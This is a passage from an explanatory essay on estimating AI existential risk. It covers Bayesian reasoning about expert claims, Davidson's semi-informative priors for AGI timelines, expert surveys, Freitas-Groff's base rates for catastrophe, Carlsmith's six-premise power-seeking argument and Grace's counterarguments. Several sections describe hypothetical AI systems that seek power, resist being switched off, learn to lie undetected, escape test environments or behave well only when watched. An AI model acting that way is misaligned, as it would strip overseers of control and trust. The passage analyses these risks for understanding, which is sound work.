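Yudkowsky thinks expertise works in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts believe these claims because they have seen the arguments, so their belief is evidence that good arguments exist. Someone who has the arguments and can assess them no longer needs that evidence, and it matters little whether the speaker is an expert.

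The first condition is that the listener can judge the argument. Yudkowsky says so too, and adds that an expert's authority always keeps some weight, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. For a listener who cannot judge the argument, Alexander's rule is correct. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, an argument's sounding convincing is no evidence that it is true.

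Screening off also fails when someone has selected the argument because it persuades. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be weighted two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The listener therefore has to know how the speaker chose what to report. Ideas about the end of the world are selected in a similar way. People repeat the gripping ones, so an argument that reaches the public is likely to be gripping whether or not it is sound. However, Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome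 argument as filtered. Someone who has heard the best case from both sides has much less reason to suspect that a speaker is hiding something.

Screening off also weakens Cegłowski's argument more than taw's or Landau-Taylor's. The robes were only a clue to the quality of the arguments, so they stop being evidence once someone has read the arguments. A record of earlier predictions that failed despite having respectable arguments behind them still matters after that, because it affects how far anyone should trust a respectable argument of this type.

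### What resemblance to a cult is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the warning about superintelligence is right, which is a probability of 10 per cent. She then learns that the people giving it remind outsiders of a cult, and judges that a false warning is ten times as likely as a true one to come from such people. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the warning is right with how probable it is if the warning is wrong, is then 1 to 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

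(1 : 9) × (1 : 10) = 1 : 90

The new probability is 1 in 91, or about 1 per cent.

She should make this update only once. Cegłowski mentions a godlike being, immortality, urgency and appeals for money. If she gave each of the four its own ratio of 1 to 10, she would arrive at odds of 1 to 90,000. But the four go together, since people who expect a godlike being will tend to hope for immortality, feel that time is short and raise money to prepare. After the first, the others add little evidence. Repeating the comparison adds even less, as when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) presented Cegłowski's talk again. And if she began at 10 per cent because so many prophecies have failed, she had already counted part of the resemblance.

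A ratio of 1 to 10 may also be too severe. If superintelligence did threaten everyone, the people who had noticed would also talk about enormous stakes, urge others to hurry and ask for funds, so these habits are of little use in distinguishing true warnings from false ones. It would be more informative to learn that believers accept whatever their leader says, or refuse to name anything that would change their minds.

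Suppose she studies the arguments and decides that they are five times as likely to look this good if the warning is right than if it is wrong. If the arguments fully screen off appearances, she should drop the ratio of 1 to 10 and multiply her original odds by five, which gives 5 to 9, or 36 per cent. If appearances still count in full, she gets 5 to 90, or about 5 per cent. The disagreement between Cegłowski and MIRI is about whether she is competent to judge what she has read, and on these numbers it changes her estimate sevenfold.

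### Motives on every side

People who distrust the warning often point to what its supporters gain from it, and a research institute devoted to the danger does have a stake in others believing in it. The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) looks to psychology to help explain why leading researchers who share humanist values disagree so strongly. Bengio, whose own work helped make modern AI possible, told TIME how hard it was to realise that work he had believed would be good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". A researcher who would rather not reach that conclusion has a motive to find the danger silly. Commentators have motives too, such as Cegłowski, who wanted the industry to attend to surveillance and poverty, which compete with a distant catastrophe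 for attention.

AI companies can profit from either position, since calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it and calling the danger fanciful may help a company escape regulation. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) complains that commercial and geopolitical rivalries are drawing attention away from the risk to humanity. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the competing companies. His complaint is more credible because it could hurt his own business, but a slowdown that bound every competitor might benefit a company that is already ahead.

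If a person's motives would lead them to say the same thing whether or not it were true, their statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1. The listener should ignore it, but it gives her no reason to believe the opposite. The same goes for accounts of where a belief came from. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, suggests that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 led people who had long discussed a hypothetical rogue AI to start thinking of it as something on its way. That may well be how it happened, but a new product can be a good or a bad reason to change one's mind.

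General claims about human bias don't settle the question either. *The Doomers Were Right*, by algon33, reports that Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander replies to this kind of argument on Astral Codex Ten that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, so anyone who says that humans panic too easily has to show that they panic more often than they ignore real dangers. A single example picked to make a point is almost no evidence for either side, and Alexander finds the same fault on his own side. Worried people like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

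### Who is worried now

In 2016 Cegłowski described the believers as a philosopher, a famous physicist and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires". The description was already incomplete because it left out AI researchers. MIRI argued that the idea looked respectable even on surface appearances, and named ten AI researchers in support, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton.

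Since then the group has come to include more of the people who build the systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio grew more concerned after ChatGPT appeared, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has said that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk. About three years earlier, Bengio was "desperate" because he could see no way to fix the problem, but he has since become much more optimistic. Cegłowski had predicted that such beliefs would be as hard to uproot as religious ones, but Bengio changed his mind once, against the interest of his own life's work, and then moved part of the way back. This does not show that he is right, but it does set him apart from the visitors in robes.

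The change in membership also bears out one of Cegłowski's fears. His favourite example of a man influenced by these ideas was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, among others, to create the laboratories that are now advancing AI. If so, Cegłowski was right that the belief would push ambitious people to build the thing they feared. That is an objection to the belief's effects, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true, and the effects are worse if it is.

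The professors disagree, so a reader who follows Alexander and defers to them gets no single answer. She can do better by looking at how individual believers have reasoned in the past. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* does this for Yudkowsky. According to the post, it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be highly confident of a fast take-off, a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because the arguments available at the time had significant gaps. Some people moved towards expecting a slower rise after others published counterarguments. Checking a record this way takes longer than noticing a resemblance to religion, but it can help a reader tell which believers reason carefully.

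## Estimating arrival and catastrophe from base rates

Seventy years of AI research have not produced superintelligence, so the success rate so far is zero. A forecaster using base rates still shouldn't put next year's chance at zero, because a run of failures is also likely when each year offers a small chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known way to turn such a run into a probability.

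### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what someone should expect tomorrow if all they knew was that the sun had risen on each of the *n* days so far. If they went by the plain proportion of sunrises, they would be certain after only three days. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then

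(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which is 4/5 after three days. Adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then taking the plain proportion gives the same answer.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. He counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field as one attempt, which gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule puts the probability of another failure at 65/66 for 2021, 66/67 for 2022, and so on. Multiplying the sixteen fractions for 2021 to 2036 gives 65/81, so the rule gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

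Davidson thinks this figure is far too high. In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, although ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. With two-year attempts, the chance of success in the first decade is 83 per cent, and with one-month attempts, 99 per cent.

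### Semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. Davidson calls his replacement for Laplace's rule a semi-informative prior because it draws on common sense and broad reference classes, but on nothing about how AI works or how close it is to the goal. The forecaster makes four choices:

- **Start date.** The year from which failures count.
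- **Trial.** What counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.
- **First-trial probability.** The chance that the very first attempt succeeds, written as 1/*N*.
- **Virtual successes.** A number *v* that expresses how firmly the forecaster holds the first-trial probability. A low *v* means that failures change the estimate quickly.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

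1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson also uses a *v* of 1 for most purposes. The chance of success somewhere in the next *m* trials is then

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The first-trial probability affects the result most, and Davidson looked to four reference classes for help with it.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability per year |
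|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Such fields often succeed; 11 examples took a median of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300, optimistically 1 in 50 |
| Other transformative technologies that researchers are working on now | Most of them will not arrive within a decade | Below 1 in 100 |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | History offers perhaps two | Below 1 in 130 |
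| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve a small share each year | About 1 in 170 |

He settled on 1 in 300, with a preferred range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. For instance, his 11 examples are all successes, and he could only guess how far to lower the estimate to correct for that.

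The formula gives a chance of about 17 per cent that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2100, assuming a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and no AGI before the end of 2026. There will then have been 70 failures since 1956, with 74 yearly trials remaining, so the chance is 74 / (300 + 70 + 74 − 1) = 74/443. The formula also reproduces figures in Davidson's report. With the same first-trial probability, it gives 16/379 for 2021 to 2036, matching his 4.2 per cent. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, it gives 80/243 for success by 2100, matching his 33 per cent. For 2027 to 2100, his preferred range runs from 6 to 30 per cent.

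The seventy years of failure hardly affect this answer. They lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, and someone who began at 1 in 1,000 would move only to 1 in 1,070. The common argument that researchers won't succeed soon because they have failed for decades works against someone who was very optimistic at the start, but in Davidson's model it cannot by itself justify a figure much below 5 per cent for 2036. Anyone with a much lower figure must have some other reason to think AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

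The start date matters little for the same reason. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability of arrival by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent, and starting in 1650 lowers it to 2.3 per cent. If we start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, it drops to 0.2 per cent. But that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the probability returns to about 3 per cent.

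### Trials measured in computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since the field has far more researchers and far better computers than it had in 1956. Davidson therefore also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1 per cent increase in all the research effort to date and as a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude required, so he gives each doubling the same chance of being the one that suffices.

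The calculation based on computing starts with the amount of computing one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million to train its language model GPT-3. Together, the lower price and higher spending amount to nearly eighteen tenfold increases in computing. Each tenfold increase contains about 231 steps of 1 per cent, and counting each step as a failed trial gives about 4,100 trials. Davidson expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered spending of $100 million and $100 billion on the largest system. The lower figure adds about 770 trials and the higher one about 1,470.

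He also had to convert his yearly first-trial probability into a probability per step. He assumed that research effort in a typical field grows by 4.3 per cent a year, and that doubling the research is worth about five doublings of computing. On these assumptions, 1 in 300 per year becomes roughly 1 in 6,000 per step. With the lower spending, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 770 / (6,000 + 4,100 + 770), or 7 per cent. With the higher spending it is 13 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the yearly version.

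Davidson's central figure for computing is higher still, because he gives half the weight to a late start date. He reasons that AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that developers would have to run it for a couple of weeks to fix its faults. If nobody could have succeeded before computers were powerful enough for this, the failures of earlier decades give us almost no information.

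| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |

After combining the three and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated the chance of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1 and 18 per cent for 2036, and 5 and 35 per cent for 2100.

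One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objects that there is no such thing as a "first trial" at building AGI, and so no sensible probability for it. Davidson grants that research does not consist of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about fifty years the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two. However, he set both kinds of model to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years, so some of that agreement was built in. The comparison shows that the shape of the model matters little once someone has chosen that hundred-year chance, but it doesn't help anyone choose it.

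A more serious weakness is that the forecaster knows nothing about AI progress except that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson calculated that if it had still not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. Someone who relied on the model alone would have grown more sceptical during the five years in which AI programs learned to write software and hold conversations. Davidson therefore presents his result as a starting point and expects forecasters to adjust it for evidence about how close the technology is.

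### Arrival forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters who do use that evidence expect AGI much sooner. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy on earlier questions). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that this happens by 2039, 50 per cent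 by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of AGI: 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Davidson's central estimate reaches 20 per cent only in 2100.

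AI researchers expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans decades before every occupation can be automated, although the first achievement is more demanding. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2059 in 2022. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to see why automating the last occupations would take another 56 years if machines could already do every task better and more cheaply, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap either. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and the survey probably under-represents those at the leading AI companies, who publish less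 in the journals and conferences from which it drew its names.

The earliest dates are for narrower or vaguer targets. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts and their definitions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 2028 as his date for an "automated coder", a program able to take over the coding at an AI company. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could score that prediction a year later.

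*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), found that forecast dates for AGI had moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends. On the forecasting site Metaculus, expected waits for "weak" and "strong" AGI had shrunk from fifty years to five years from 2025, even for definitions that require skill in robotics. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues see the agreement between independent methods as a reason to take the shift seriously. The agreement is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all watch the same AI products and read each other's forecasts. One shared mistake could therefore move all the dates together.

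Sarma and colleagues also point out that nobody can check how well any of these methods predicts AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has yet come true. Differences in definition explain part of the disagreement, but people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different dates. The review therefore advises governments to use the forecasts to prepare for a range of futures rather than build policy around a single date.

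None of these dates is a forecast of superintelligence. A program could meet LEAP's definition by outperforming a good lawyer, a good engineer and a good accountant, and still fall short of the best humans in every field. In the first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

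### Base rates for catastrophe after arrival

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the danger after AI more capable than humans arrives. He used them to estimate the probability of human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. The table gives his weighted average for each class over fifty years, with the range of individual estimates in brackets.

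| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or otherwise newly capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6.0% (near 0 to 50%) |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | – |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening or important | 3.9% (0.6 to 6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3 to 17.8%) |
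| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0 to 0.10%) | 30.5% (34 to 69%) |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% (near 0 to 58.5%) | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% (4.7 to 50%) |

Several entries are proxies for the intended quantity. The figure for products is the rate of serious defects, and the control figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms society. The average for AI's share of the economy must also be wrong, since it is lower than the smallest estimate in its range.

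The species class produces the highest figures for extinction, though not for control of resources. About half of all very large animal species (megafauna) died out soon after humans arrived. But Freitas-Groff also wanted to count intelligent animals that had not caused extinctions. Dividing 50 per cent by the eight species of great ape gives about 6 per cent, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.1 per cent. The figure therefore varies more than four-hundredfold, depending on whether we compare superhuman AI with humans, great apes or primates in general.

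The figure for inventions comes from a variant of Laplace's rule. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed proportion is zero. Freitas-Groff adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After *k* harmless inventions, the estimate for the next one is 0.5 / (*k* + 1), which gives about 6 per cent for seven inventions and 0.6 per cent for 81. Counting broad categories of invention instead of single inventions therefore gives a shorter list and a higher estimate. As he acknowledges, the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary cases, because there are no real extinctions to count.

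Using other extinction threats as the reference class gives the lowest estimates. For example, extrapolating from past attacks gives bioterrorism roughly a one in 90,000 chance each year of killing eight billion people. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably understates the danger from AI, since a program with goals might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. However, scientists have checked how an asteroid could kill everyone, and nobody has been able to do the same for AI.

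Across all the classes, he puts the probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The ordinary average is about 4 per cent, while the geometric average, which very small numbers pull down strongly, is about 0.03 per cent. AI's share of control ranges from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of 16 to 26 per cent. He expects the probability of existential catastrophe to lie between the extinction and control figures, because humans could survive but lose power permanently, and control by AI need not be a catastrophe if people fare well under it.

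Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and urges readers to adjust the results. His figures are best read as probabilities given arrival, since several of them cover the first fifty years after the invention of superhuman AI. Multiplied by the 17 per cent from Davidson's yearly model, the two averages give an overall chance of extinction of about 0.7 per cent and 0.005 per cent. With LEAP's 80 per cent, they give 3.2 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Both arrival figures concern AGI, so they are likely to be too high for superintelligence. Choosing between the arrival figures changes the answer by a factor of five, while choosing between the averages changes it by more than a hundred, so a sceptic and a worried person could agree about dates and still have most of their disagreement left.

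### Spreading probability over scenarios

Some forecasters instead describe a few possible futures and give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. In a simple scenario analysis for this century, AI might stagnate, improve gradually while remaining a tool, or become superintelligent. The forecaster estimates the chance of catastrophe in each future, multiplies it by that future's probability, and adds up the results. Suppose a sceptic gives these futures probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 per cent, and puts the chance of catastrophe in them at zero, 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.045 + 0.5, or about 0.5 per cent.

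The choice of scenarios can determine much of this result before anyone looks at the evidence. A forecaster with no strong opinion may give stagnation, gradual progress and superintelligence a third each. If stagnation is then split into a funding collapse, a technical plateau and a legal ban, equal weighting leaves superintelligence with a fifth. Splitting superintelligence into a sudden and a slow version instead raises its share to half. The scenarios may also overlap. Gradual improvement that continues for decades can end in superintelligence, so a forecaster who counts every slow path as "gradual progress" makes superintelligence unlikely by definition.

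Leaving a scenario out has an even larger effect. LEAP asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it, which left no option for people who expected AI to stall. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the same kind of world more modestly, as one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers. But LEAP asked which scenario would best match reality, so anyone who expected stagnation had to count it as slow progress, and the answers don't show how likely the panel thought stagnation was. In the same question, LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would eventually pick each scenario, which can differ from the probability of the scenario itself.

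LEAP later used two of these scenarios to ask about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans in both mental and physical tasks. With these estimates, a 10 per cent chance of the rapid scenario and a 90 per cent chance of the slow one give an overall risk of 2.8 per cent. At even odds, the overall risk is 6 per cent. Making the rapid scenario five times as likely only about doubles the total because the slow scenario already carries a 2 per cent risk.

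### Which sceptical premises have weakened

Scenario analyses that make superintelligence unlikely usually assume that AI progress will soon stall, and this assumption has weakened more than any other. Forecast dates have moved earlier under every method in the RAND review, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. A plateau is still possible, but a forecaster who gives it most of the probability now needs a specific reason, such as a shortage of money or electricity.

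Hanson's 2019 claim that human-level AI is at least a century away has also lost support. The median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster now both think human-level AI is more likely than not to arrive this century, even under a demanding definition. On Davidson's model, the earlier decades of failure to build it were never strong evidence for Hanson's claim.

Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that capable programs may take a long time to change the world. The researchers' date for full automation has moved from 2164 to 2116, then 2098, in successive surveys, but it is still a lifetime away. Forecasts of AGI also don't establish that superintelligence will follow quickly. That depends on whether programs that match good professionals can improve themselves far beyond the best humans, and nobody has a base rate for that.

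The new dates barely affect the premise that superintelligence would probably be safe if it arrived. An earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, which the LEAP panel gave as a reason why rapid progress is more dangerous. But Freitas-Groff's classes are as relevant as they were in 2023, and a sceptic can accept a date in the 2030s and still defend a low probability of catastrophe.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider any analysis that relies on a late arrival if AI programs complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they largely take over more than half of AI research. A sceptic who writes down such conditions in advance, with the probability that would follow from each, lets other people check whether the estimate responds to evidence.

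## Building the case for danger step by step

Freitas-Groff's base rates put the chance of extinction after arrival between one in 10,000 and one in six. People who find that range too wide to be useful often turn to the inside view and ask how developers would build advanced AI and what it would then do. The best-known attempt to put numbers on the answer is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, who then worked on existential risk at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith splits one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability.

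His central idea is that power helps with almost any goal. A program that understands the world well enough to make good plans will usually achieve more if it has money, computing power and influence, and if nobody can switch it off. It may therefore have a reason to gain power even though its developers never wanted it to. Unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, a capable program with a conflicting goal might work against the people trying to contain it.

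The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have a fairly accurate model of what they would gain from having power over people. A system can meet this definition without being superintelligent, because it needs only a few powerful skills to count as advanced.

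### The six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as they accumulate.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
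| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, for instance over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65 per cent for arrival is his own forecast, based on other work at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he does not argue for it. Most forecasters have moved their dates earlier since he wrote, but even certainty about arrival would raise his total only from 5 to 8 per cent. The 8 per cent is his implied probability of catastrophe given arrival, and it comes entirely from the other five premises.

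He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80 per cent because planning and an understanding of the world would be useful for so many jobs. His main doubt is that collections of specialised programs might do the same jobs without any of them acting as an agent.

Carlsmith gives the premise about difficulty only 40 per cent. Developers currently select systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, so he expects it to be very hard to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Developers can also limit its abilities and monitor it, and ordinary testing should expose many faults. He worries most about systems that are extremely useful and pass every test. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keeping them in a laboratory,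 where they design vaccines and business strategies in return for food. When the next pandemic started, or an election looked close, somebody would want to give the chimpanzees more access to the world, even if everyone knew the risk.

Even then, Carlsmith does not treat serious damage as certain, because he expects "warning shots", in which people catch weaker systems lying, breaking out of a test environment or gaining access they should not have. He gives three reasons why these might not be enough. Developers may fix only the symptom, since penalising a program for lying can teach it to lie without being detected. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. And some developers will carry on anyway, which puts pressure on the careful ones to do the same.

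Carlsmith also gives the premise about scale 40 per cent, because $1 trillion of damage is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina but far short of ending human control. People sometimes hold back from a technology, as when several countries cut their use of nuclear power after accidents and scientists left human cloning alone. But Carlsmith points out that climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. He does not assume sudden progress or a takeover by a single AI. Many competing systems could leave humans without power, much as chimpanzees have none although no single human rules the world.

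Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the total for power-seeking that does not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising the first five probabilities to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 per cent would double the original total, and few readers would notice a change of that size in any one of them. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

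He also states two doubts from the outside view. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed. He notes that most of the people he discusses these questions with are friends and colleagues, who are there largely because they are worried, and that he chose to work on the subject for the same reason. This is the problem of filtered evidence again, and he knows of no good way to correct for it.

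Carlsmith says he tried, hazily, to allow for these doubts in the numbers. The 5 per cent is therefore not a pure inside view, and anyone who combines it with a base rate risks counting the same doubts twice.

### Whether capable programs would pursue goals

Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote one of the most thorough sceptical replies to arguments of this kind, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She examines a simpler and bolder argument than Carlsmith's: superhuman AI will have goals, they will be terrible by human standards, and so the future will very likely be bad. Her objections are still relevant to his premises.

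She begins with the word "goal-directed", which she thinks covers very different things. At one extreme is a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. For many such measures, it would have a reason to control everything that could affect its score. But no physical system can do all the calculation that perfect maximising requires. Grace also describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. A household robot might run on an enormous list of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and it could keep a house tidy for years without ever considering whether controlling the property next door would reduce the dust.

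Economic pressure need not push developers toward dangerously single-minded software, either. If pursuing a goal single-mindedly has destructive side effects, customers will suffer smaller versions of them and prefer less single-minded products. Grace observes that employers often favour staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

In one of the futures she sketched in 2022, customers mostly wanted programs like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That future has not come about, and AI companies now sell programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says that the move toward agents is well under way, because assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with more freedom to act and the market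 rewards this. That supports Carlsmith's premise about incentives. It is weaker evidence that the programs have goals in the dangerous sense, since a program can finish a long coding job by applying habits it learned in training. A program finding its own way round a restriction to finish a task is stronger evidence, because one of Carlsmith's planners might do that and Grace's robot would not.

Grace also doubts that a program's goals would have to be terrible. People differ in their values too, so some difference from one's own values is tolerable, and AI may learn human values closely enough to stay within that range. Face-generating programs, for instance, learn from examples and almost never leave out the nose. She adds that only very long-term goals would give a program much reason to take over. Someone who cares about winning the timed chess game in front of them should not stop to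 build a fortune to pay for better chess later.

Experience with chatbots partly supports her. Nielsen describes how training on people's ratings of answers made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier programs, which often gave offence. Developers can evidently shape what a program does in ordinary use. But the change is easy to undo. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Politeness is also observable behaviour, so it does little to answer Carlsmith's worry about systems that behave well because they are being observed.

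### Whether superhuman ability would bring decisive power

Grace disputes the claim, common among people worried about AI, that humans rule the other species because they are more intelligent. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people discovered, built and organised. So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

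Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and trust, and people may choose not to give an AI any of these. Its owners would probably keep what it earned. People could narrow the gap in ability by using AI tools that act less independently, and they would have reason to prefer those tools wherever they did not trust an agent. A takeover is also not the best plan for most goals. Grace gives the example of her own wish for some good romance. She says controlling the universe would no doubt help, but would take far too much effort to be worth considering.

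These are strong objections to the idea that one slightly superhuman program would quickly defeat everybody. Grace largely accepts that they are weaker when applied to large numbers of much better programs. She guesses that AI would beat humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. She also thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over, and that nobody has worked out how much AI labour there would be or how much of it would serve the systems' own ends. Nielsen argues that whoever can build one such program can run a million copies. He also doubts that people would withhold authority from AI, since the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if its leaders were killed.

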